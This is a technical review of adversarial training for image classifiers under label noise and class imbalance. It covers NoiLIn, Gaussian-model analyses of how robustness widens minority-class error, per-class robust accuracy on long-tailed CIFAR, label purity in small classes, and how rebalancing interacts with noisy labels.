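Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues deliberately added wrong labels during adversarial training in *NoiLIn* (2021). Their method flips a new random selection of labels in every epoch, and flips a larger share once robust overfitting begins. It substantially reduced robust overfitting and also improved several stronger adversarial training methods.

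The earlier experiments used a different kind of noise, which explains the apparent contradiction. Sanyal and colleagues corrupted the labels once, before training. A truck labelled automobile kept that label in every epoch, and the network could reduce its loss on the image to zero by memorising it. In NoiLIn the same truck may be labelled automobile in one epoch, truck in the next ten and frog after that, so no wrong label lasts long enough to be worth memorising.

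The average loss makes the difference exact. Suppose each epoch flips the label $y$ with probability $\tau$ and spreads the errors evenly over the other $K-1$ classes. If $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$, the average cross-entropy for that image is

$$-(1-\tau)\log p_y \;-\; \frac{\tau}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne y}\log p_j$$

This is smallest when $p_y = 1-\tau$ and every other class gets $\tau/(K-1)$. With ten classes and $\tau = 0.1$, the network minimizes its average loss by giving the recorded class 90% and each other class about 1.1%. The loss is then about 0.54, and greater confidence would raise it. Redrawn noise thus limits confidence, much like training on deliberately softened labels. A fixed wrong label sets no such limit, so the loss keeps pushing the network towards 100% for the wrong class.

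The benefit depends on the amount. At $\tau = 0.9$ with ten classes, the formula gives every class 10%, so the labels carry no information. Zhang and colleagues' method raises the rate only when overfitting appears, which avoids regularising the network before it needs it.

Redrawing the flips does not correct errors already in the dataset. If a truck is labeled automobile, the average target at $\tau = 0.1$ is still 90% automobile and only 1.1% truck. The network still learns the mistake, although the injected noise keeps it from becoming fully confident.

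## How does class imbalance weaken robustness, and for which classes?

Class imbalance can make a classifier fragile on rare classes even when every label is correct. Standard adversarial training on long-tailed data leaves the rare (tail) classes with little robustness, while the common (head) classes can become more robust than they would be with balanced data. This happens because training minimises the average loss over all images. When an attack makes trucks and automobiles hard to tell apart, the network makes fewer mistakes overall by predicting the more common class.

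### Two classes of unequal size

*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument exact for a simple model in which the images of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The two classes have different means, $\theta^+$ for the minority and $\theta^-$ for the majority, but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The majority class is $R$ times as common. A linear classifier multiplies the features by weights $w$, adds an offset $b$, and predicts the minority class if the result is positive. The model assumes unlimited training data, so any harm to the minority class comes from the class proportions, not from a shortage of examples.

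Hu and colleagues compared two classifiers. The ordinary one makes the fewest errors on unaltered images, and the robust one makes the fewest errors when an attacker may change each image within a budget $\epsilon$. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. On unaltered images, the ordinary classifier has these error rates:

$$\text{minority: } \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{2} + \frac{\log R}{r}\right) \qquad \text{majority: } \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{2} - \frac{\log R}{r}\right)$$

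Here $r$ is the distance between the class means in units of the noise, given by $r^2 = u^\top \Sigma u$ with $\Sigma u = \theta^+ - \theta^-$. The robust classifier's error rates on the same unaltered images have a similar form:

$$\text{minority: } \Phi\!\left(-c + \frac{\log R}{s}\right) \qquad \text{majority: } \Phi\!\left(-c - \frac{\log R}{s}\right)$$

The weights of the robust classifier point along a vector $v$ that solves

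$$\Sigma v = \theta^+ - \theta^- - 2\epsilon\,\partial\|v\|_q$$

and the two constants are $s^2 = v^\top \Sigma v$ and $c = v^\top(\theta^+ - \theta^-)/2s$. The last term of the equation pulls the weights towards zero. For an $L_\infty$ attacker, $q$ is 1 and the derivative $\partial\|v\|_q$ is the sign of each weight. If the noise is independent with variance 1, the equation then subtracts $2\epsilon$ from the size of each difference between the means and drops every feature whose difference is smaller than that.

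The robustness constraint usually turns the weights towards features that an attacker cannot easily overturn, which makes $c$ smaller than $r/2$ and raises the error of both classes. It also shrinks the vector, so $s$ is smaller than $r$. Dividing $\log R$ by this smaller number magnifies the effect of the imbalance, which raises the minority error and lowers the majority error.

The shrinkage can be interpreted as the effect of an attacker who can move every truck image towards the automobiles and every automobile image towards the trucks. The robust classifier therefore has to treat the classes as if they were closer together. The closer they are, the less information an image gives about its class, and the more the best prediction depends on which class is more common.

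Hu and colleagues also showed that the equation for $v$ has the same form as linear regression with a penalty on coefficient size that is proportional to $\epsilon$. In the regression model of Hao and Zhang, a short coefficient vector protected against attacks. When the classes are unequal in size, however, the same shortening hurts performance on the smaller class.

If the noise is independent and equal in all features and the attacker has an $L_2$ budget, the weights keep their direction. Two classes of equal size then lose no clean accuracy, but with unequal classes the shrinkage still moves errors from the majority to the minority, which is the only harm in this case.

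### A worked example

Hu and colleagues gave an example with 52 features, each with noise of variance 1. The two class means are $+1$ and $-1$ in 4 strong features, and $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ in the other 48, which are weak. The attacker can change every feature by up to 0.75, which is enough to reverse the sign of the class means in the weak features but not in the strong ones. The majority class is $R = e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as common as the minority class, so $\log R = 2$.

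The ordinary classifier uses all 52 features. The means differ by 2 in each of the 4 strong features and by 1 in each of the 48 weak ones, so $r = \sqrt{4 \times 4 + 48 \times 1} = 8$. The minority error is $\Phi(-4 + 0.25)$, about 0.009%.

The robust classifier subtracts $2\epsilon = 1.5$ from each difference. This leaves 0.5 for each strong feature and removes the weak ones, so $s = \sqrt{4 \times 0.25} = 1$ and $c = 2$. The minority error becomes $\Phi(-2 + 2)$, which is 50%, and the majority error becomes $\Phi(-2 - 2)$, about 0.003%. Because $s$ has shrunk from 8 to 1, the class ratio has eight times the effect.

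The same model also determines the errors under attack, which Hu and colleagues did not address. The table adds these errors and the case of two equal classes.

| | Equal classes, either class | Unequal classes, minority | Unequal classes, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, unaltered images | 0.003% | 0.009% | 0.001% |
| Ordinary classifier, attacked images | 89.4% | 93.3% | 84.1% |
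| Robust classifier, unaltered images | 2.3% | 50.0% | 0.003% |
| Robust classifier, attacked images | 30.9% | 93.3% | 0.6% |

When the classes are equal in size, the robust classifier is a reasonable trade-off because both classes lose about 2 points of clean accuracy while their error under attack falls from 89% to 31%. When the sizes are unequal, the majority class gets nearly all the benefit. The minority class loses half its clean accuracy and, with these numbers, is exactly as vulnerable to attack as before.

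The robust classifier has the lowest possible error under attack over all images, 11.7%. This error is low because the minority class makes up only 11.9% of the images. A threshold halfway between the classes would treat them equally but raise the error to 30.9%. Always predicting the majority class would give an error of 11.9%, barely higher than the best robust classifier's, because that classifier almost always misclassifies minority images under attack.

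The harm grows quickly with the imbalance. At the same budget, the robust classifier's minority error on unaltered images is 2.3% when the classes are equal in size, 10% at a ratio of 2, 35% at a ratio of 5 and 62% at a ratio of 10. The ordinary classifier's minority error is only about 0.01% at a ratio of 10.

Hu and colleagues' theorem covers only clean accuracy. For every $R$ above 1, the accuracy gap between the majority and minority classes is wider for the robust classifier than for the ordinary one. The difference between the two gaps also grows with $R$, as long as no class has an error above 50%. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for accuracy under attack, using a similar Gaussian model. In that model, the sign of the offset $b$ determines which class has more errors, and it is the same class for unaltered and attacked images. An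 offset that favours the common class therefore gives the rare class more errors on both.

### Data with heavy tails

The result depends on the shape of the distribution. Gaussian data contain very few extreme values, so an image far out on the truck side is almost certainly a truck, however rare trucks are. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails make extreme values common. In such data, an extreme value is weak evidence for either class, and a large enough imbalance can outweigh it.

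They considered an $L_\infty$ attacker and noise of scale 1 in every feature. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the class means in any one feature. If the imbalance ratio $R$ is at least $2 + 4D^2$, the best ordinary classifier and the best robust classifier both assign every image to the majority class. When $D = 1$, this happens at ratios of 6 or more. The robustness constraint then no longer widens the gap between the classes, because the ordinary classifier already gets every minority image wrong.

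Robustness can even narrow the gap if the classes are far apart. With a ratio of 10 and an attacker's budget of at most a quarter of $D$, the robust classifier makes more errors than the ordinary one on the majority class and fewer on the minority class, provided that $D$ is above about 7 and both classifiers have finite offsets.

Hu and colleagues trained classifiers at class ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10 on artificial Gaussian data, two classes from MNIST, and cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They used linear models for the first two datasets and a network with two linear layers for CIFAR-10. Whenever the classes were unequal, adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy between them. On the Gaussian data and MNIST, the extra gap grew with the ratio, as the theorem predicts. On CIFAR-10, it shrank to almost nothing at ratios of 5 and 10, because ordinary training had already brought accuracy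 on the smaller class close to zero.

Hu and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to a more scattered distribution of images, and further tests suggested that insufficient training was not the cause. But the experiment used a two-layer network, which classifies photographs poorly. A ResNet keeps much more accuracy on small classes under ordinary training, so that accuracy can fall further. The Gaussian model may therefore describe the direction of the effect in modern networks better than this small experiment suggests.

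### How the average hides the weak classes

Adversarial training minimises the robust risk averaged over training images, so each class counts in proportion to its size. The class-balanced risk, which weights all classes equally, is the relevant measure for anyone who wants every class to be safe. This matters because an attacker can choose to attack only trucks, even if the training set contained few of them.

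Zhang and colleagues derived an exact expression for the gap between these two averages. Let $e_i$ be the robust risk of class $i$, $p_i$ its share of the training images, and $K$ the number of classes, with class 1 the largest. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e_i \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i e_i \;=\; \sum_{i=2}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{K} - p_i\right)\big(e_i - e_1\big)$$

The result follows because the weights $1/K - p_i$ sum to zero over all classes. Subtracting $e_1$ from every risk therefore leaves the weighted sum unchanged and removes the term for class 1.

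For two classes with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and robust risks of 0.3 and 0.8, the right-hand side is $(0.5 - 0.1)(0.8 - 0.3) = 0.2$. This matches the difference between the class-balanced risk, 0.55, and the frequency-weighted risk, $0.27 + 0.08 = 0.35$. The gap is larger in Hu and colleagues' example, where the robust classifier fails on 11.7% of attacked images when the classes are weighted by frequency and on 47% when they are weighted equally.

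The identity holds for any classifier and any data, at any point in training. A class adds to the gap if it is both smaller than average and less robust than the largest class. If all classes are equally robust, the gap is zero, whatever their sizes.

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) report in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* that, on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, standard adversarial training reached 24.6% overall robust accuracy under AutoAttack but only 15.6% when every class counted equally. The two figures would be equal on a balanced test set, so the overall figure probably gives the large classes more weight.

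Zhang and colleagues used the identity to interpret a bound on the final model's robustness. For $T$ training steps, let $A_t$ be the risk of the model after step $t$ on adversarial examples made against the model before that step, with classes weighted by their training frequency. Let $B_t$ be the same risk with all classes weighted equally. In its simplest form, the bound is

$$\text{final class-balanced robust risk} \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(B_t - A_t\big) \;+\; \text{drift}$$

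The drift term grows with the distance between the adversarial examples of successive steps. Standard adversarial training reduces $A_t$ but ignores $B_t - A_t$, so it can improve its own objective while the difference between classes grows. It also does not limit the drift. The upper bound is weaker evidence than the identity, because a larger bound does not prove that the actual risk is larger.

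### How training attacks can reinforce the bias

Adversarial training makes its own training examples, so a model that favours the head classes also affects the examples it will learn from. Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (2021), give a formula that helps to explain how. For a network whose last layer has a weight vector $W_i$ for each class, the attack on an image of class $y$ pushes the image's internal features in the direction

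$$\sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(W_i - W_y)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network currently gives to class $i$. The attack therefore pushes hardest towards the wrong classes that the network already finds most likely.

Suppose a network trained on long-tailed data gives a picture of a truck a probability of 0.30 for truck, 0.60 for automobile and 0.10 for all other classes combined. Automobile then has about 86% of the probability given to wrong classes, and so the same share of the weight in the sum. If automobile dominates in this way for most trucks, attacks on trucks push in much the same direction. The few trucks in the training set then produce adversarial examples too similar to prepare the network well for attacks in other directions. Meanwhile, the many automobiles produce adversarial examples near the boundary, and the network learns to classify that region as automobile.

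The errors of trained networks fit this account. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, found that networks often classify attacked tail images from long-tailed CIFAR-10 as head classes. In two-dimensional plots by Zhang and colleagues, tail-class adversarial examples covered a narrower range when they came from a network with standard adversarial training than when they came from one whose loss corrected for class frequency.

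Neither result proves that the attacks make the bias worse. A biased classifier would send tail images to head classes even if the attacks had not contributed to the bias, and two-dimensional plots of this kind distort distances. Wu and colleagues offer some evidence that the attacks are the smaller part of the problem. They corrected for class imbalance in the loss that guides the attack, in the loss that updates the parameters, and in both. Changing the parameter updates had the more noticeable effect.

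The bias also appears inside the network. Wu and colleagues found that the last layer's weight vectors tend to get shorter from head classes to tail classes, which lowers the scores of tail classes. *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that tail classes occupy a smaller part of the network's feature space than head classes, so the model tends to assign inputs to head classes.

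Xian and colleagues connect such differences to robustness through the margin, the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the last layer's weight vectors have length 1, and a change of size $\epsilon$ in the image moves its features by at most $L\epsilon$, then no attack smaller than the margin divided by $2L$ can change the answer. A bias that lowers the score of "truck" or raises the score of "automobile" reduces the margin of every truck image, and so reduces the size of attack that the image is guaranteed to withstand.

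### Robust accuracy class by class

Wu and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of adversarial robustness on long-tailed data. They trained networks on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and tested them on the balanced test set. With adversarial training, both clean and robust accuracy fell from the head classes to the tail. Clean accuracy in the tail also fell more steeply than with ordinary training, a pattern that Hu and colleagues later derived for the Gaussian model. At an imbalance ratio of 50, adversarial training lowered overall clean accuracy from 77.16% to 62.33%.

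Robustness falls as the imbalance grows. Wu and colleagues report these accuracies over all ten classes for standard adversarial training. The number of training images is calculated from the usual formula for class sizes.

| Imbalance ratio | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 20,400 | 79.45% | 35.51% |
| 20 | about 17,000 | 74.09% | 32.02% |
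| 50 | about 14,000 | 62.33% | 28.15% |
| 100 | about 12,400 | 56.72% | 25.97% |

To separate the effect of imbalance from that of having less data, Wu and colleagues also trained on a balanced set of the same total size. At a ratio of 50, the balanced set has about 1,400 images per class, while the long-tailed set ranges from 5,000 in its largest class to 100 in its smallest. Training on the smaller balanced set lowered accuracy in every class compared with the full dataset. With the long-tailed set, the tail classes did badly, but the head classes were more robust than the same classes in the balanced baselines.

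Head classes can become more robust without extra images. The largest class has 5,000 images in both the full dataset and the long-tailed one. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to the network's tendency to predict head classes. If a network tends to predict "airplane" for ambiguous images, an attacker has to alter a picture of an airplane more to change the prediction.

Averages over all classes hide most of the effect of imbalance on robustness. At an imbalance ratio of 10, 45% of the images that Wu and colleagues' network classified correctly were still classified correctly under attack, and at a ratio of 100, 46% were. Judged by these two numbers, imbalance lowers accuracy in general but does not make the network's correct answers easier to overturn.

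Results for separate groups of classes contradict that reading. Zhang and colleagues report results for standard adversarial training at imbalance ratios of 10 and 100, and Zhao and colleagues at a ratio of 50. Both teams use wide residual networks and a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. They define the tail as the smallest 80% of classes, which is eight of the ten in CIFAR-10. Both report accuracy for the tail and for all classes, from which we can calculate the accuracy of the two head classes.

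| Imbalance ratio | Head, clean | Head, robust | Tail, clean | Tail, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.0% | 77.6% | 68.9% | 24.5% |
| 50 | 96.9% | 81.8% | 49.3% | 13.1% |
| 100 | 93.3% | 82.4% | 40.5% | 10.9% |

When the imbalance ratio rises from 10 to 100, robust accuracy falls by more than half on tail classes and rises by about 5 points on head classes. Part of the tail loss comes from lower clean accuracy, since an image that the network already misclassifies cannot count as robust. But the attack also overturns a larger share of the network's correct answers on tail images, about 65% at a ratio of 10 and 73% at a ratio of 100. On head images, that share falls from 19% to 12%, so the two changes nearly cancel in the average.

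The rise in the head classes' robustness is good evidence that imbalance itself has an effect. These two classes together have about 8,900 training images at a ratio of 10 and only 8,000 at a ratio of 100, yet they become harder to attack. The eight tail classes shrink from about 11,600 images to 4,400, and they become less robust both because they have fewer examples and because they count for less in the average loss that training minimises.

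Training methods designed for long-tailed data reduce the decline but do not stop it. Xian and colleagues compared four such methods on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. When the imbalance ratio rose from 10 to 100, the range of tail-class robust accuracy across the methods fell from 19.6–26.2% to 13.2–21.1%. Each method lost between a fifth and a third of its robust accuracy in the tail, and a smaller proportion of its overall robust accuracy. Standard adversarial training, tested only at a ratio of 100, reached 11.2% in the tail.

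The direction of these curves is more reliable than their exact values. Xian and colleagues give different values in different places for the same method at the same ratio, such as 20.0% and 21.05% for their own method's tail accuracy. Their overall CIFAR-10 figures are also far higher than those of other teams. For standard adversarial training at a ratio of 100, they report 45.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Wu and colleagues measured 25.97%.

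### Classes that are hard even in balanced data

A class can be fragile even when it has as many training images as the others. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, measured accuracy class by class on balanced datasets. On CIFAR-10, "cat" was much more vulnerable to attack than the other classes. Networks with ordinary training also showed differences between classes, and adversarial training tended to widen them.

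Benz and colleagues then looked for the source of these differences. For each network, they measured how far its accuracy on each class was above or below its average. They compared these profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two profiles of the same shape. On CIFAR-10, the similarity between different architectures was always above 0.93, and it stayed above 0.97 when they changed the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). On ImageNet, five adversarially trained architectures had similarities above 0.92. The same classes are hard for very different networks, which suggests that the images are the cause.

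The likely reason is that some classes resemble each other. Cats and dogs, which had the lowest accuracies in CIFAR-10, share many visual features. This is a conjecture, but Benz and colleagues support it with counts of which classes the network confuses. It also agrees with the Gaussian model, where a smaller change to an input is enough to get it misclassified when classes lie close together.

The spread of each class matters as well as distance. In a 2021 analysis cited by Hu and colleagues, Han Xu and colleagues studied two equally common Gaussian classes, one with more variance than the other. The robustness constraint again widened the accuracy gap between the classes. Class size and class difficulty can therefore both widen this gap.

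The usual experiments on long-tailed CIFAR-10 partly confuse class size with class difficulty. They normally assign class sizes in alphabetical order, so airplane is always the largest class and truck the smallest. The eight tail classes in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues include cat and dog, which would be weak even with 5,000 images each. Some of the gap between head and tail classes at any single imbalance ratio is therefore due to difficulty rather than size.

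Comparisons that keep the classes fixed avoid this problem. The same eight classes form the tail at imbalance ratios of 10 and 100, so their difficulty cannot explain why their robust accuracy falls from 24.5% to 10.9%. Wu and colleagues' balanced control set also lets us compare each class with itself. A stricter test would be to shuffle the class sizes and retrain, so that cat is sometimes the largest class and sometimes the smallest. That would show how much robustness a class loses by being small, and whether hard classes lose more than easy ones.

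## What does a given rate of wrong labels do to a small class?

A small class loses robustness even when every label is correct, and wrong labels make this worse. Most mislabelled images come from large classes, and when some of them are given a small class's label, that class has few correct images to outweigh them. A noise rate that seems moderate for a whole training set can therefore make a rare label almost meaningless.

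### Counting the images behind each label

Take long-tailed CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 100, with 12,406 images from 5,000 airplanes down to 50 trucks. At 40% symmetric noise, an image gets each of the nine wrong labels with probability 0.4/9, or about 4.4%. For a class with $n_i$ of the $N$ images, the expected number of images with that observed label is

$$m_i = (1-\tau)\,n_i + \frac{\tau}{K-1}\,(N - n_i)$$

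Here $\tau$ is the noise rate and $K$ is the number of classes. The first term is the number of correct labels, so the label purity is that term divided by $m_i$. Of the 50 trucks, 30 keep their label. The other classes hold 12,356 images, and 4.4% of these, about 549, are mislabeled as trucks.

| Class | True images | Correctly labelled | Images from other classes | Label purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
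| Airplane | 5,000 | 3,000 | 329 | 90% |
| Automobile | 2,997 | 1,798 | 418 | 81% |
| Bird | 1,796 | 1,078 | 472 | 70% |
| Cat | 1,077 | 646 | 504 | 56% |
| Deer | 645 | 387 | 523 | 43% |
| Dog | 387 | 232 | 534 | 30% |
| Frog | 232 | 139 | 541 | 20% |
| Horse | 139 | 83 | 545 | 13% |
| Ship | 83 | 50 | 548 | 8% |
| Truck | 50 | 30 | 549 | 5% |

Most labels include around 500 images from other classes, but the number of correctly labelled images falls a hundredfold from airplane to truck. For six of the ten labels, more than half of the images are mislabelled. The images labelled truck include about 222 airplanes, 133 automobiles, 80 birds and 48 cats, so trucks are only the fifth most common class among them.

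Even at a noise rate of 3.5%, half of the images labeled "truck" are not trucks. About 48 trucks keep their label, and 48 other images are mislabeled as trucks.

*CARE* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measured the same pattern on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10 and 50% label noise. Wrong labels made up 36.0% of the images in the group of largest classes, 56.9% in the middle group and 72.8% in the group of smallest classes. The formula gives about 36%, 55% and 73% if each group holds a third of the classes.

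The noise also hides the imbalance. In the CIFAR-10 example, 3,329 images are labeled airplane and 579 are labeled truck, so the observed ratio is only 5.7. Anyone who counted labels would conclude that the dataset was mildly uneven, even though it contains just 50 trucks.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data*, call this "distribution inconsistency". They criticise earlier work for assuming that every class has a similar share of wrong labels. They define purity slightly differently, as the share of images under a label that belong to the most common true class. By that measure the truck label is 38% pure, because airplanes are the most common true class under it and make up 38% of its images.

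Asymmetric noise can instead raise the observed ratio. With the usual flips at 40%, 20 of the 50 trucks are relabeled as automobiles and no other images are relabeled as trucks, so the truck label has 30 images, all correct. The airplane label gains 718 birds, and the observed ratio rises from 100 to about 191. The horse label gains 258 deer in addition to its 139 horses, which lowers its purity to 35%. Lu and colleagues report a purity of 53% for a tail class under 40% asymmetric noise at a ratio of 10, close to the 54% that these flips give the horse label at that ratio.

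### Three datasets with the same noise rate and imbalance ratio

To build a dataset with 40% label noise and an imbalance ratio of 100, an experimenter has to decide when to add the noise and which wrong labels to assign. Research groups have made different choices, so their datasets have little in common.

Lu and colleagues first reduce the classes to a long tail and then add noise that does not depend on class size, as in the example above. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2025) follow the same order in *Dual-granularity Sinkhorn Distillation for Enhanced Learning from Long-tailed Noisy Data*.

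In their 2023 work on adversarial training, Li and colleagues instead add noise to the full, balanced dataset and then delete images according to their observed labels. They chose this order to guarantee every class at least one correctly labelled image. Because the deletion is random within each label, 60% of the images under every label are still correctly labelled. The observed ratio is exactly 100, but the true ratio is only 5.7, because many trucks remain under the labels of larger classes.

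Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Logit Adjustment for Learning with Long-Tailed Noisy Data*, build the long tail first but send more of the wrong labels to larger classes:

$$T_{ij} = \tau\,\frac{n_j}{\sum_{k \neq i} n_k} \qquad (i \neq j)$$

Few images are then mislabelled as trucks. The truck label keeps 30 correct images and gains about 28 from other classes, for a purity of 52%. Chen and colleagues write that this rule keeps the imbalance ratio, but it does so only roughly. A mislabelled airplane cannot receive the label airplane, so that label loses 2,000 images and gains only about 1,422 from other classes, which lowers the observed ratio to 77.

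| How the data are built | Purity, largest class | Purity, smallest class | True ratio | Observed ratio | Share of true trucks labelled truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail first, then even noise | 90% | 5% | 100 | 5.7 | 60% |
| Noise first, then deletion by observed label | 60% | 60% | 5.7 | 100 | 5% |
| Long tail first, then noise in proportion to class size | 68% | 52% | 100 | 77 | 60% |

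The top two rows show opposite problems. Adding the noise last leaves most trucks correctly labelled, but most images labelled truck show something else. If the deletion comes last, most images labelled truck are trucks, but 549 of the 579 trucks carry another label.

This difference changes what a network learns even from unlimited data. Ordinary training teaches a network to predict the label that images of a given kind carry most often. When the long tail is built first, 60% of trucks are labelled truck. When the noise is added first, 38% of trucks are labelled airplane and only 5% are labelled truck, so a network that minimises the average loss should call a truck an airplane. The same holds for frogs, horses and ships. Giving each observed label equal weight would correct this, because trucks make up a far larger share of the images labelled truck than of those labelled airplane.

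Papers do not always make the method clear. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise*, build the long tail first and then apply a transition matrix, but don't give its entries. Lu and colleagues say their own matrix, which depends only on the noise rate, differs from the one in an earlier version of Wei and Shi's paper.

Datasets with natural errors involve the same choice. Lu and colleagues reduce CIFAR-10 by its true classes and then substitute human annotators' labels, so purity can fall in the small classes. Chen and colleagues reduce Animal-10N and Food-101N by sampling from each labelled class. This keeps each label's original purity on average, so their reduced datasets do not test what happens when errors from large classes swamp a small one.

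### How much signal remains for a balanced classifier

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) showed exactly how wrong labels change class-balanced error (one minus class-balanced accuracy) when there are two classes.

Let trucks be the minority class and automobiles the majority. Among images labelled truck, a share $\alpha$ are really automobiles, and among images labelled automobile, a share $\beta$ are really trucks. Each share is one minus the purity of the label. In a small class, these shares can differ greatly from the rates at which labels flip, and *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) warns against confusing the two.

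Suppose a classifier gets a share $e_+$ of true trucks wrong and a share $e_-$ of true automobiles wrong. Scored against the noisy labels, an automobile labelled truck counts as an error whenever the classifier correctly answers automobile. The two measured error rates are therefore

$$\tilde e_+ = (1-\alpha)\,e_+ + \alpha\,(1-e_-) \qquad \tilde e_- = (1-\beta)\,e_- + \beta\,(1-e_+)$$

Averaging them gives

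$$\widetilde{\mathrm{BER}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\mathrm{BER} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

where BER is the true class-balanced error and $\widetilde{\mathrm{BER}}$ is the one measured on noisy labels. As long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, a classifier with a lower true error also has a lower measured error. The best classifier is therefore the same for clean and noisy labels, and nobody needs to know the noise rates to find it. Menon and colleagues also found that, among weighted sums of the two error rates, only those with equal weights keep such a straight-line relation under every mixture of the two classes.

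The guarantee concerns the order of the classifiers, but the differences between them shrink by the factor $1-\alpha-\beta$. If every label flips with probability $\tau$ and the majority class is $R$ times as large as the minority, the factor is

$$1-\alpha-\beta = \frac{R\,(1-2\tau)}{\big(1-\tau+\tau R\big)\big((1-\tau)R+\tau\big)}$$

| Noise rate | Equal classes | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
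| 10% | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.068 | 0.008 |

At 40% noise and an imbalance ratio $R$ of 100, 98.5% of the images labelled truck are automobiles. With the same noise and equal classes, two classifiers whose true balanced errors are 10% and 30% have measured errors of 42% and 46%. At a ratio of 100, their measured errors are 49.67% and 49.84%, a difference that sampling error can easily hide. For large $R$, this difference is roughly proportional to $1/R$, so ten times the imbalance reduces it to about a tenth.

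Menon and colleagues proved that a trained model's excess balanced error on clean data is at most a constant times the square root of its excess loss on the noisy data, divided by $1-\alpha-\beta$. At 40% noise, a class ratio of 100 requires an excess loss about 650 times smaller than equal classes do for the same guarantee. Because this is an upper bound, a particular model may need a smaller reduction.

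The factor also depends on how the experimenter built the dataset. If the experimenter adds the noise first and then deletes examples by their observed labels, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.4 at any ratio, and the factor stays at 0.20. At the same noise rate and a nominal ratio of 100, the signal left in the two datasets differs about 25-fold.

The formula assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that if this chance varies from image to image, the best classifier for balanced error generally differs between clean and noisy data.

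For example, at 40% noise and an imbalance ratio of 100, about 40.2% of all images carry the label truck, and the best balanced classifier predicts truck whenever the probability of that label exceeds 40.2%. An ordinary automobile has a 40% chance of carrying the label truck, just below the threshold. A confusing automobile with a 45% chance is above it, so the classifier would predict truck.

Natural errors probably vary in this way. *Noisy Ostracods* (2024) describes an imbalanced dataset of ostracods, tiny crustaceans, with hand-checked labelling errors. A training method based on a transition matrix performed poorly even with the true matrix. The paper suggests that error rates for each class do not describe real mistakes well enough.

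### Why rebalancing by class counts can misfire

Methods for long-tailed data usually require the size of each class. Some give images from small classes more weight in the loss. Logit adjustment instead adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score during training and leaves it out at test time, so that the scores do not favour common classes.

Lu et al. and Chen et al. argue that such methods fail under label noise because the observed class frequencies differ from the true ones. Chen et al. plot this difference for a long-tailed version of CIFAR with human labelling errors. But the result of Menon et al. implies that the true frequencies are not always the right ones to use, because the observed frequencies give the correct balanced threshold for a two-class network trained on noisy labels.

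In the example above, that threshold is 40.2%. The class counts used to set it have to match the labels that the network is trained on. If someone used the true share of trucks, about 1%, but left the labels uncorrected, the classifier would call everything a truck, because every image has at least a 40% chance of the label truck. If they corrected the labels but kept the old counts, an image would need a 40.2% probability of being a truck before the classifier called it one, although the balanced rule for clean data requires only 1%.

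Even when the counts match, rebalancing gives wrong labels more influence. In the ten-class example with even noise, mislabelled images have 40% of the total weight in ordinary training. If each observed label gets equal total weight, their share rises to 58%, because the labels of small classes, which are more often wrong, now count as much as those of large classes. Weights based on the true class sizes would raise it to 82%. With unlimited data, this would not necessarily mislead a classifier, but a real network can memorise the mislabelled images, and doing so lowers the training loss more when those images have extra weight.

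Experiments on noisy long-tailed data give mixed results for rebalancing. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10 and 40% symmetric noise, Lu and colleagues measured 34.53% accuracy for ordinary training and 29.07% for logit adjustment. They attribute the drop to misplaced emphasis on mislabelled images. Hong and colleagues used nominally the same setting but trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 100. They measured 34.28% for logit adjustment, which is almost no loss.

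Hong and colleagues also report accuracy by class size for the influence-balanced loss, another reweighting method. Even with noisy labels, it raised accuracy in the 30 smallest classes from 16.93% to 26.48%, but it lowered accuracy in the 30 largest from 46.77% to 42.77%, and average accuracy barely changed.

On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 40% symmetric noise, Hong and colleagues found that logit adjustment raised accuracy from 47.81% to 52.05%, while the influence-balanced loss lowered it to 41.93%. At the same ratio and 50% noise, Chen and colleagues list a much larger gain for logit adjustment, from 39.70% to 78.74%. Their noise assigns wrong labels in proportion to class size, so about 42% of the images labeled as the smallest class still belong to it, and the imbalance ratio among the noisy labels is 72. That probably makes rebalancing easier, but the two sets of results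 are only roughly comparable because Chen and colleagues took their figures from earlier work with its own training procedure.

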